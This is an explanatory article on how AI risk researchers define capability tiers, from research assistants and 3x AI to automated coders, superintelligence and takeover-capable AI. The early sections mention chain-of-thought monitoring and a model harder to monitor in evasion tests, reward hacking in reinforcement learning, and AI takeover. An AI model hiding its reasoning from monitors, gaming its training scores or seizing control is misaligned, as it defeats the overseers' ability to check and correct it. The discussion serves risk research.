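# Capability Tiers for AI Risk, from Research Acceleration to Takeover

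## Why grade AI systems by capability

A capability tier is a named level of AI ability. AI risk researchers use tiers to say which dangers arise at which stage of AI development and which safeguards suffice against them. Common tiers range from AI that makes an AI company's own researchers somewhat faster to AI that could seize control from the people running it. Researchers disagree about how to define nearly all of these tiers.

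Whether a safeguard is enough for "powerful AI" depends on how capable that AI is, and at what, which the term doesn't specify. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses it for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), thinks it likely within a year or two if current trends hold. One possible safeguard is reading what a model writes to itself. Today's leading models work through hard problems in text before they answer, and their developers can check that text for signs of trouble. This check is useful only while the model cannot do anything difficult without writing the steps down. When the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. It also said that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could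 evade oversight, a decline it called serious, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Reading the text might therefore be enough for Astra but fail for a somewhat more capable successor that can plan silently.

Capability tiers give researchers a shared vocabulary for debating AI risk. Two researchers who disagree about whether monitoring will work can first check that they have the same sort of system in mind. The forum essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, the source of several definitions now in use, offers its levels mainly for such discussions.

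Tiers can also trigger action. A company's policy may require it to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and a tier used this way is called a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fried, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach this threshold. A threshold needs a more precise definition than a tier used only in discussion, because someone has to decide whether a model has met it, and that person may have a financial stake in the decision.

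### The older labels

Two older terms were long used for the purpose that capability tiers now serve, but neither serves it well. Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI, as summarized by the educational site AISafety.info, as AI with at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Whether a system meets this definition depends on historical events as well as on the software. Suppose a system would remake the economy over fifteen years if nothing better came along, but two years later a successor arrives and does it in three. The earlier system's abilities don't settle whether it was transformative. A safety team also couldn't test for the property before release, because the evidence would appear years later in growth statistics.

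People use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean many different things. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but this doesn't specify which people or which tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified because they could do so many kinds of tasks.

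More evidence about what AI systems can do has not brought these camps together. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model had done, but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. The same thing happened with Astra. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Goertzel, an AGI pioneer who uses the model, finds that it lacks a creative spark, while another pioneer, Joscha Bach, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. Bach's objection is to how the model learns, which someone judging the danger it poses can mostly set aside.

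Under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the arrival of AGI could affect which OpenAI technology Microsoft could use and how the two companies divided revenue. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they dropped the AGI condition and set fixed dates instead, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to models and products.

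That left the word free for other uses. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI as well. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including a newer version of Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Because the term is so loose, Brockman's and Hong's statements don't necessarily contradict each other.

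### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to keep the term usable by dividing it into levels. Their scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level. The scheme also has a level 0, below the five levels in the table, for things that involve no AI, such as a calculator.

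| Level | Standard of performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The game-players Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
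| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. ChatGPT was therefore at level 1 in September 2023, although it wrote short essays and simple code at level 2.

The grid clears up a confusion over whether AGI has arrived. People who say it came in 2023 are talking about breadth, while people who say it hasn't come yet are often talking about depth. Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition should depend on what a system can do and not on whether anyone has deployed it, since law and custom can keep a capable system from being used. The term "transformative AI" is flawed because its definition does depend on deployment.

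The scheme has gaps as a tool for judging risk, though. Its designers did not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, and they left the benchmark for others to build. They did suggest that economic disruption and job losses go with the Expert level, and most of the extreme risks with Exceptional or Superhuman. But a standard that covers most tasks can miss the few that matter for risk. AISafety.info describes an AI that nobody can shut down simply because it is so good at hacking. Such a system could be mediocre at nearly everything else, and would then be classified as narrow AI. Morris and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that an AI with strong chemical engineering skills and weak ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination.

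### Concepts behind the tiers

Most of the risks that tiers track start from misalignment, when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the extreme case, misalignment leads to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control and people cannot take it back. In a report that AISafety.info summarises, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces this risk to systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make plans in pursuit of goals, and understand their own situation with respect to the people around them. A small group of people could also use an AI to take over without misalignment.

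A tier describes what a system could do. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether the system will do it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. It also depends on who has the model. Anyone who copies the model weights, the large set of numbers produced by training, has the model. A thief with enough computers can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals, so theft becomes more serious with each tier.

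Tiers also come up in arguments about how fast AI will improve, because AI now helps to build AI. Progress depends on labour, computing power (compute) and algorithms. Labour is the work of researchers and engineers. Compute trains the models and runs the experiments that show which ideas work. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability, and better ones come from labour and experiments together. If AI made a company's researchers and engineers effectively five times faster, research might not go five times faster, because the staff would still have to wait for the same chips.

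The evaluation group METR has tried to separate these inputs at one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it spent eleven weeks on the company's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The doubling is uncertain, since other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

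Developers use compute for two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and learns a great deal about the world as a result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to produce agents that can complete long tasks. It is also a likely source of misalignment, because a model can learn to get high scores without doing what the developer wanted.

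METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that the agent is expected to complete with a stated reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of twelve hours completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert twelve hours, though it may need far less time to do them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. The twelve-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the available tasks were still hard for the model. Tenfold increases in task length also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the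 step from three minutes to thirty much easier than the step from thirty minutes to five hours.

### The ladder in outline

The lowest tier is research assistants. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that by January 2026 these had become an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline at leading AI companies. The next tiers, such as 3x AI and 10x AI, are graded by how much they speed up a company's research staff. An automated coder can take over the company's software engineering, and a superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's research better than the best humans. Top-expert-dominating AI beats top experts at virtually any task a person could do remotely, at comparable cost and higher speed. Takeover-capable AI could plausibly seize control, or let its users do so, despite efforts to stop them, though people dispute both its definition and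 where it ranks. Transformatively useful AI is a more hopeful milestone, at which wide use of the systems would substantially lower the risk from later ones.

### What a good definition needs

A tier definition should be clear enough that two informed people with the same facts about a system would place it in the same tier. This takes care, because a model's ability depends on how it is set up. The AGI Society notes that on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a definition didn't specify tools and budget, people would disagree about which score reflects Astra's real level.

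It should also be checkable before the danger it warns of arrives. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgment came almost four months after 15 July, even though the reviewers had unusual access. Ordinary tests may not provide an earlier check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research.

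A capability tier should be defined so that reaching it changes what can go wrong or which safeguards still work. A round-number score on a test is easy to check, but reaching it may not change the danger.

An AI system's capability tier should not depend on outside circumstances. Suppose two companies run the same model and one has ten times as many chips. Overall AI progress will speed up more at the company with more chips, so a tier defined by overall progress would put the same model in two different tiers. This is the main reason *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades systems by their effect on labour alone, though it acknowledges that even labour acceleration partly depends on outside factors.

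These requirements conflict. Test scores are the easiest measure to check but tend to be the least directly related to the risk. At the highest tier, whether an AI could take over depends partly on how closely its developers watch it and how well everyone else has prepared, so a definition that leaves out these factors may no longer describe the danger people fear.

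## Grading by how much AI speeds up research work

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, published in late 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed grading AI systems by how much they speed up the staff of an AI company. He worries about AI that greatly accelerates research of every kind, and he singles out AI research because faster progress there could soon produce far more capable systems. The scale starts with 3x AI and 10x AI, followed by top-expert-dominating AI and then "very generally superhuman" AI, which Greenblatt thinks is very hard to say much about.

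### The definition

An AI accelerates research labour Y times if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work Y times faster would. For example, a company has 3x AI if it would be indifferent between keeping every AI system released since January 2023 and giving them all up for staff who get three hours of work done in every hour, whether they are coding, thinking or sitting in meetings.

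Greenblatt compares every AI with the same January 2023 baseline, so scores from different years are comparable. If the baseline were instead ordinary working practice at the time, workers in 2026 would already be using the AI of 2025, and a very helpful system could still score close to 1.

The company can spend up to as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries. One commenter on the post thought some limit of this kind was unavoidable, because an AI may be able to do a task only with an absurd amount of computing. But the limit makes a system's rating depend on price as well as ability. A system that would triple the staff's effective speed but cost fifty times their salaries to run is not yet a 3x AI, though it could become one when chips get cheaper, even if its abilities stay the same.

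The company also gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt its work to the AI and use it widely, during which nobody retrains the model or finds better ways to draw out its abilities. In practice, a better model often arrives before that period ends, so the full speedup from any one system may never appear in a company's records.

Greenblatt excludes hardware research for convenience. He also excludes time spent waiting for chips, and suggests considering only how much AI speeds people up on tasks that a shortage of computing power doesn't delay. He expects the numbers to carry over to other research done entirely in software if its results are as easy to measure and developers have optimised the AI for it as heavily.

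### Other things "three times faster" could mean

A company could honestly report very different multipliers for the same AI. People tend to judge how much AI helps them by asking how much longer their current work would take without it. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that the answer might be anywhere from 3x to 20x, but that AI was speeding up engineering labour at OpenAI and Anthropic by only about 1.6x. The figures differ because people who have AI take on more of the tasks it does quickly, including many of low value and some they previously lacked the skill to do.

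METR (2026) found a similar gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't that important to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high, since people in an early 2025 METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

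Having Y times as many employees is a different measure, which Greenblatt calls parallel labour acceleration in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He now calls his own measure serial labour acceleration. He considers ten times as many people much less useful than the same people working ten times faster. Many research steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding staff does little to shorten the wait. The share of work done by AI is even harder to interpret, since AI could do 90% of the work while accelerating labour by far less than 10x.

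Some of the largest multipliers come from counting code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this increase would imply for labour acceleration, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't speed up the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the simplest standard economic model, eight times the code then multiplies a researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

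In this calculation, labour acceleration comes out close to 3 whether AI makes coding about four times faster or 23 times faster. To produce eight times the code, researchers would have to code nearly all day at the lower speed, while at the higher speed they would have moved most of their time to other work. After allowing for the possibility that AI-written code is wordier or less useful, Kwa settled on about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree. Three months earlier, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55x for Anthropic.

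The comparison with faster employees is imperfect. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that sped-up staff without AI would still write less code than ordinary staff with it, because writing everything by hand would still take a lot of effort. They would do more of other kinds of work instead. Anyone estimating Y therefore has to compare the value of two different mixes of work, which can't be done by measuring time alone.

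### What 3x and 10x AI look like

Greenblatt's 3x AI generally feels about as smart as a weak junior engineer, someone in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. But it knows far more, works very fast, is very persistent, and is better at acting independently and sorting out software problems. It sometimes seems really dumb and can be badly unreliable. Some of the speed-up comes from the AI working closely with an engineer in a code editor, and some from longer tasks it does by itself, asking for help when it needs it.

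A 10x AI feels as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It keeps the advantages in knowledge and speed, and extends some of them, but is still somewhat less robust than a human.

These were rough guesses, and readers disputed them. One commenter expected a 3x AI to be smarter than Greenblatt described, and thought it plausible that OpenAI's o3 already felt as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. If so, an AI could match the description of a 3x AI without making anyone's work three times as fast.

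Greenblatt also guessed how long a task each level could handle, adding question marks to show he was unsure. He paired 3x AI with tasks that take a person four hours, and 10x AI with tasks that take two days. The first pairing now looks wrong, because AI seems to have reached the four-hour task length well before the 3x speed-up. In April 2026, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimated that Anthropic's best internal model matched a typical company engineer on tasks of about five hours, but that engineers were getting a speed-up of only 1.6x. The comparison is loose, because the earlier guess was about tasks in general, the later one was about engineering, and both 2026 figures are estimates.

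### Why labour

Greenblatt declined to define his tiers by task length, partly because he wasn't confident that it would turn out to be the key variable. He also had no good sense of what an AI at each length would feel like, or of how anyone would measure the length even in principle. METR has since largely addressed this second concern by publishing time horizons, but Greenblatt's doubt that task length is the key variable looks more justified than it did in 2024.

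Greenblatt had different reasons for passing over Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which link a model's abilities to the protections it needs. When he wrote, Anthropic had not defined any level above the third, and it planned to define the higher ones by the protections they would require. He had seen conversations go wrong because people expected those levels to mean different things. The levels are also circular for his purpose, since someone who wants to know whether a certain protection is enough for a model learns little from a label that means "a model that needs this protection".

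He thinks purely qualitative descriptions, such as "as smart as a junior engineer", are often worth mentioning, but people disagree radically about which systems fit them, as in the dispute over o3.

The most serious alternative was to measure overall AI progress, which is closer to what people fear but varies with how many chips a company has. Greenblatt also considered measuring algorithmic progress alone. This would exclude hardware growth but still reflect the compute bottleneck, and he saw little benefit in it for technical discussions of misalignment. A researcher studying whether an AI could sabotage the system monitoring it needs to know how capable the AI is, which has little to do with the company's chip supply.

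### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt did estimate what each level would do to overall progress. He assumed that two-fifths of AI progress comes from software, and that AI leaves the other three-fifths unchanged. He then reduced the gain in labour by a "tax", t, for the compute bottleneck. The tax is the share of the added speed that a company loses because its experiments have to wait for chips. This gives:

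overall progress = 2/5 × ((Y − 1)(1 − t) + 1) + 3/5

With 3x AI, staff do two extra units of work for every unit they did before. A 25% tax leaves one and a half of those extra units, so software improves at 2.5 times its old rate. Software's two-fifths share of progress becomes 2/5 × 2.5 = 1, and adding the unchanged three-fifths gives an overall rate of 1.6 times the old one. The table shows the overall speedup under this and other assumptions.

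| Assumption about the compute bottleneck | 3x AI | 10x AI |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck (t = 0) | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Greenblatt's central guess in 2024 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Half of the gain lost (t = 50%) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Software speeds up by the square root of Y | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Greenblatt's revised formula of 2026 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Greenblatt's central guess for 10x AI implies a tax of about 39%, well above the 25% he used for 3x AI. When a reader asked about the difference, he compared it to tax brackets. Compute becomes a larger bottleneck as labour speeds up, so the first doubling of labour loses less than the fourth. On his figures, the first two extra units of work lose 25% of their value and the next seven lose about 43%.

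He also called the square root of the labour multiplier a reasonable starting guess for the bottleneck. Under this much harsher assumption, ten times the labour makes software improve only about 3.2 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.9 times its old rate, far below his central guess.

Two people could agree that a system is a 10x AI and still disagree about whether its owner would make a little under two years of progress in a year or more than four and a half. For 3x AI the range is only 1.3 to 1.8 years. This is a good argument for defining the tiers by labour, because a definition based on overall progress would bring the disagreement into every conversation about whether a safeguard works. The main drawback is that Greenblatt chose AI research because accelerating it could quickly lead to much more capable systems, and the 10x label doesn't specify how quickly that would happen.

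Greenblatt changed the conversion in 2026, and Redwood Research now takes the rate of progress in algorithms to be labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means computing power for experiments. Multiplying both inputs by four would make a company's research four times faster, while multiplying only labour by four would make it about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt also raised the share of overall progress that comes from algorithms from two-fifths to about two-thirds, which makes the overall gain from 4x labour about 1.75. The new formula has a more severe bottleneck than his 2024 guess, but for 3x AI the greater weight on software nearly offsets this. The figure for 10x AI drops to 2.7. He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put a 10x AI's effect on overall progress at about 1.7 or 3.7.

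The disagreement looks even larger over how much labour acceleration it would take to double overall progress. Greenblatt's new formula gives about 5.3x. He understands the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require around 8x. Anthropic, in material published with its model Mythos Preview, estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. A poll of 130 of its research staff had given a median uplift of about 4x, so Greenblatt reads the estimate as about 40x, and he is very skeptical of it. Even with an exponent of 0.3, the least favourable he considers plausible, doubling progress would take only about 21x. He allows that the poll may have captured general impressions with no clear link to labour acceleration, in which case the 40x isn't comparable with the other figures.

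Kwa used the same exponents to reconcile the claim that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive with the claim that its progress had accelerated by well under 2x. If eight times the code means 2.8 times the effective labour, then research goes only about 1.8 times faster. Counting the third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs lowers the figure to about 1.5. The same data and assumptions could therefore support a figure of 8x, 2.8x, 1.8x or 1.5x for one company in one quarter.

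### Which work counts as labour

The main objection to the definition, raised in the comments on Greenblatt's post, is that older models may already count as accelerating labour by more than 2x, though hardly anyone would have described them that way. Companies use existing AI systems to write and grade much of the material that trains new reasoning models. The critic asked whether a company could build equally good models on the same budget if its employees thought twice as fast but could not use earlier AI in this way. Perhaps it couldn't, because the whole method might fail without AI in the training process. If so, the older model used for this work, perhaps something like GPT-4.1, was already worth more to the company than doubling the speed of its staff, which puts it above 2x under the definition.

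Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do. He noted that letting AI generate data can't count in general, because that would include reinforcement learning itself, but it would count where employees would otherwise have generated the data themselves. He admitted this makes the definition less precise. He suggested a clearer option for the near term, which is to count only research engineering and ask how much more productive AI makes the engineers. Researchers could in principle measure this with trials that compare people working with and without AI, but he thought this version would mean less in the long run.

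The critic then pointed out that the narrower definition could make the opposite error, rating an AI too low. An AI might be mediocre at the work people usually do but extremely good at mass-producing the practice tasks on which new models train. If those tasks were valuable enough, the AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate, while still rating below 2x. The critic thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the narrower definition for now.

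In a further reply, the proposed test was that a system would qualify if either the work that humans would otherwise do went twice as fast because of it, or overall AI progress was more than 1.5 times faster. METR used a similar either-or test when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One of the dangers it looked for was AI speeding up researchers more than tenfold "or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion".

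The either-or test does cover the critic's case. Under both of Greenblatt's conversions, making overall progress 1.5 times faster requires labour acceleration of roughly 2.7x. An AI that helps only by doing the staff's ordinary work would therefore meet the labour condition first, and the progress condition would matter mainly for AI that helps in some other way.

But the progress half also brings back the outside factors that Greenblatt wanted to avoid. The reply suggested that progress might count if it was faster "for whatever reason". If so, a company could move its AI up a tier by buying more chips. Progress is also hard to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would be well above the 1.5x threshold, but according to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies.

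### The level Greenblatt left out

Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included AI that can fully automate AI research, which the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* calls a superhuman AI researcher. His scale makes a large jump from 10x AI, whose weaknesses human colleagues can still cover for, to top-expert-dominating AI, which can have almost no weaknesses. An AI might be able to run all of a company's research and still fall short of the higher level because of a remaining weakness such as poor vision. Greenblatt therefore thinks full automation probably falls below top-expert-dominating AI on the scale.

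Continuing the series to 30x or 100x wouldn't fill the gap well. He guesses that top-expert-dominating AI might accelerate labour by more than 30x, but calls this very unclear because it would depend heavily on the AI's cost and speed and on how much of the research could run in parallel. He expects the multiplier to become less helpful for telling systems apart once human labour is obsolete, partly because those systems are so hard to picture.

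## Grading by which human researchers an AI could replace

Greenblatt expects his multiplier to become less useful once human labour is obsolete. Other researchers build their scales around that point, grading an AI by whose work it could take over. They usually start with an AI company's programmers, then its researchers, then experts in nearly every field.

Replacement is easier to picture than a multiplier. Most people can imagine an AI company with no human programmers, but judging whether an AI is worth as much as tripling the staff's speed requires comparing two quite different mixes of work. Replacement would also be a bigger break with the past. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that tractors and combine harvesters have made farming far more productive, yet they would stand idle if people stopped farming. In every major sector of the economy, removing the humans has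 always meant losing all output. An AI that could keep research going by itself would be the first exception. At some later point, human help would no longer affect how fast AI improves, so a company's staff could not slow the work by refusing to do it.

### The *AI 2027* tiers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has four replacement tiers, the lowest of which is the superhuman coder. By the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

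A company with 200 research engineers would therefore have 6,000 agents, each able to finish in one day a job that takes the company's best engineer 30 days. Only the finishing time counts, so the agents don't have to write or think 30 times as fast. They have to cover every researcher's specialty, but they don't need research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company.

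Lifland and Jurkovic also list the steps from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, to a superhuman coder. The AI would first have to manage month-long projects in fairly small codebases, with clear instructions and tests to check its work. It would then have to handle codebases of more than half a million lines, and after that work from a vague description without tests. Next it would have to handle several projects that must fit together, then do the specialised work of AI companies, and finally reach the required speed and numbers.

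This amounts to 900 times the output of a staff whose members were all as good as the company's best engineer, which is far more than replacement requires. A company could therefore do without its engineers well before it had a superhuman coder. The 5% budget also brings in an outside factor of the kind Greenblatt tried to avoid, since a company with few chips might not be able to run enough agents to qualify.

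The next tier is the superhuman AI researcher. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies the same two factors of 30 to the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Above this level there are no humans to compare an AI with, so Kokotajlo and Lifland use the gap between human researchers as their unit. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median. They measure distance in doublings of skill, so twice the distance means the ratio is squared. If the best researcher is 4 times as good as the median, the AI has to be 16 times as good as the best.

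People do disagree by about this much. The AI Futures Project reports that in 2026 Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio to 4 for research taste. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Steve Newman, a critic of the forecasts in *AI 2027*, quotes a guess of 10 for how well researchers use computing power. The two figures measure slightly different skills, but they show that how capable an AI must be to reach this tier depends on how much human researchers differ in skill, which nobody has measured well.

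Artificial superintelligence, the top tier, has the same doubled gap at every cognitive task, but the gap being doubled is between the best and the median professional in a whole field rather than between colleagues at one company.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AIs in the four tiers would improve AI software 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast as humans alone would. These forecasts are not part of the definitions, so an AI could belong to a tier even if it sped up progress by less than they guessed.

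### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved to a weaker headline milestone, the automated coder. By its mid-2026 definition, the leading company has an automated coder if it "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding".

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact test for an automated coder. A company has one if, after removing all its human coders and giving the AIs 5% of its compute, it would progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

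This test is much weaker than the project's shorter description suggests, which is an AI that can fully automate the company's coding. The test only requires the AI working alone to match the engineers working without AI. But the project expects that when the first automated coder arrives, AI will be making human engineers somewhere between 20 and 32 times as productive at coding. Taken literally, then, the company would still lose at least 95% of its coding output if it fired the engineers, though it could recover some of that by giving the AIs more compute.

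Cotra calls this kind of break-even point parity. She expects humans to still be better than AI at many important subtasks at that point. On her scale, parity falls between adequacy, when AI can just barely make progress without people, and supremacy, when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. Her test for full automation of AI research is somewhat stricter than parity. It is met if the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% after firing all its technical staff. She admits that the 25% is arbitrary, but it limits how much human help can matter at that tier, and the automated-coder test sets no such limit.

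A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the lay-off test is ambiguous. No company faces this choice, and imagining the outcome doesn't settle a dispute, because a company that chose either option would probably fall behind and go out of business. The reader also couldn't tell how dispensable the engineers had to be. Losing them might be a catastrophe or a big but manageable setback, or the company might have fired them already because they weren't worth their pay.

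In its reply, the project conceded the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. The second half of the complaint does have an answer. The test compares two losses, so the AI would qualify even if losing the engineers would be a catastrophe, as long as losing the AI would be worse. The first half stands, because nobody can run the comparison, and people who agree on all the facts about a company could still disagree about which loss would be worse.

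Another reader suggested checking whether a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its software engineers. This would be much easier to observe, but it depends on prices. A company that halved the cost of running the same AI would seem further from the milestone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought about this kind of replacement for years but still pictured the automated coder very differently. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an AI would need an 80% time horizon of one year to qualify, while Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the gap partly to different views of how reliable the AI would have to be, and partly to different ways of counting the time for work that many people do in parallel.

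A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised a harder case for any replacement tier. Suppose AI made a company's software development 10 or 100 times faster, but one unsolved weakness left the AIs stuck without help from human engineers. The AIs would fail the automated-coder test, yet the company would be improving its software fast enough that it should worry anyone who fears rapid AI progress. Measuring the labour multiplier would reveal this danger.

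### How the higher tiers changed

The AI Futures Project also revised the tiers above the coder, mostly by dropping the factors of 30.

| Tier | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best researcher's job, with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | Has as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the best researcher, using 1% of company compute; must also be an automated coder |
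| Superintelligent AI researcher | Twice the human gap, in doublings of skill | Twice the human gap, in standard deviations; same compute limits |
| Artificial superintelligence | Twice the human gap at every cognitive task | Twice the human gap in 95% of US remote jobs, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare |

The coding budget is larger than the research budget because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

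Measuring researchers in standard deviations requires only a ranking, so nobody has to say that one researcher is "four times as good" as another. But it makes the tier depend on how exceptional the company's best researcher is, so a company could raise the requirement for its own AI by hiring more people. If the best researcher is one in a hundred, they are about 2.3 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher must be three times as far above the median, at 7 standard deviations, which would be roughly one person in 700 billion. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, the requirement rises to 9.3 standard deviations, or about one person in a hundred billion billion.

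The project noticed a similar problem with superintelligence, where the requirement could vary with the size of a profession and the competence of its members. To standardise the comparison, it now defines the "median professional" as whoever would be in the middle if everyone who took the SATs (the American college admission tests) had trained for the job.

### Top-expert-dominating AI

Greenblatt introduced this tier in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* to mark the point when human cognitive labour is totally obsolete. The AI must be strictly better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning those that people can do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast, at no more than five times the cost.

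Greenblatt found two problems with the obvious definition. The first is that the comparison with experts can become circular. As AI improves, a top expert might hand over most decisions to it. An AI compared with that expert would in effect be competing against itself, and could fail to "beat the experts" however good it was. He therefore compares the AI with experts who have access only to the AI systems available by January 2023, the same baseline he uses for labour acceleration. This also avoids a comparison with future people whom AI has made far more capable.

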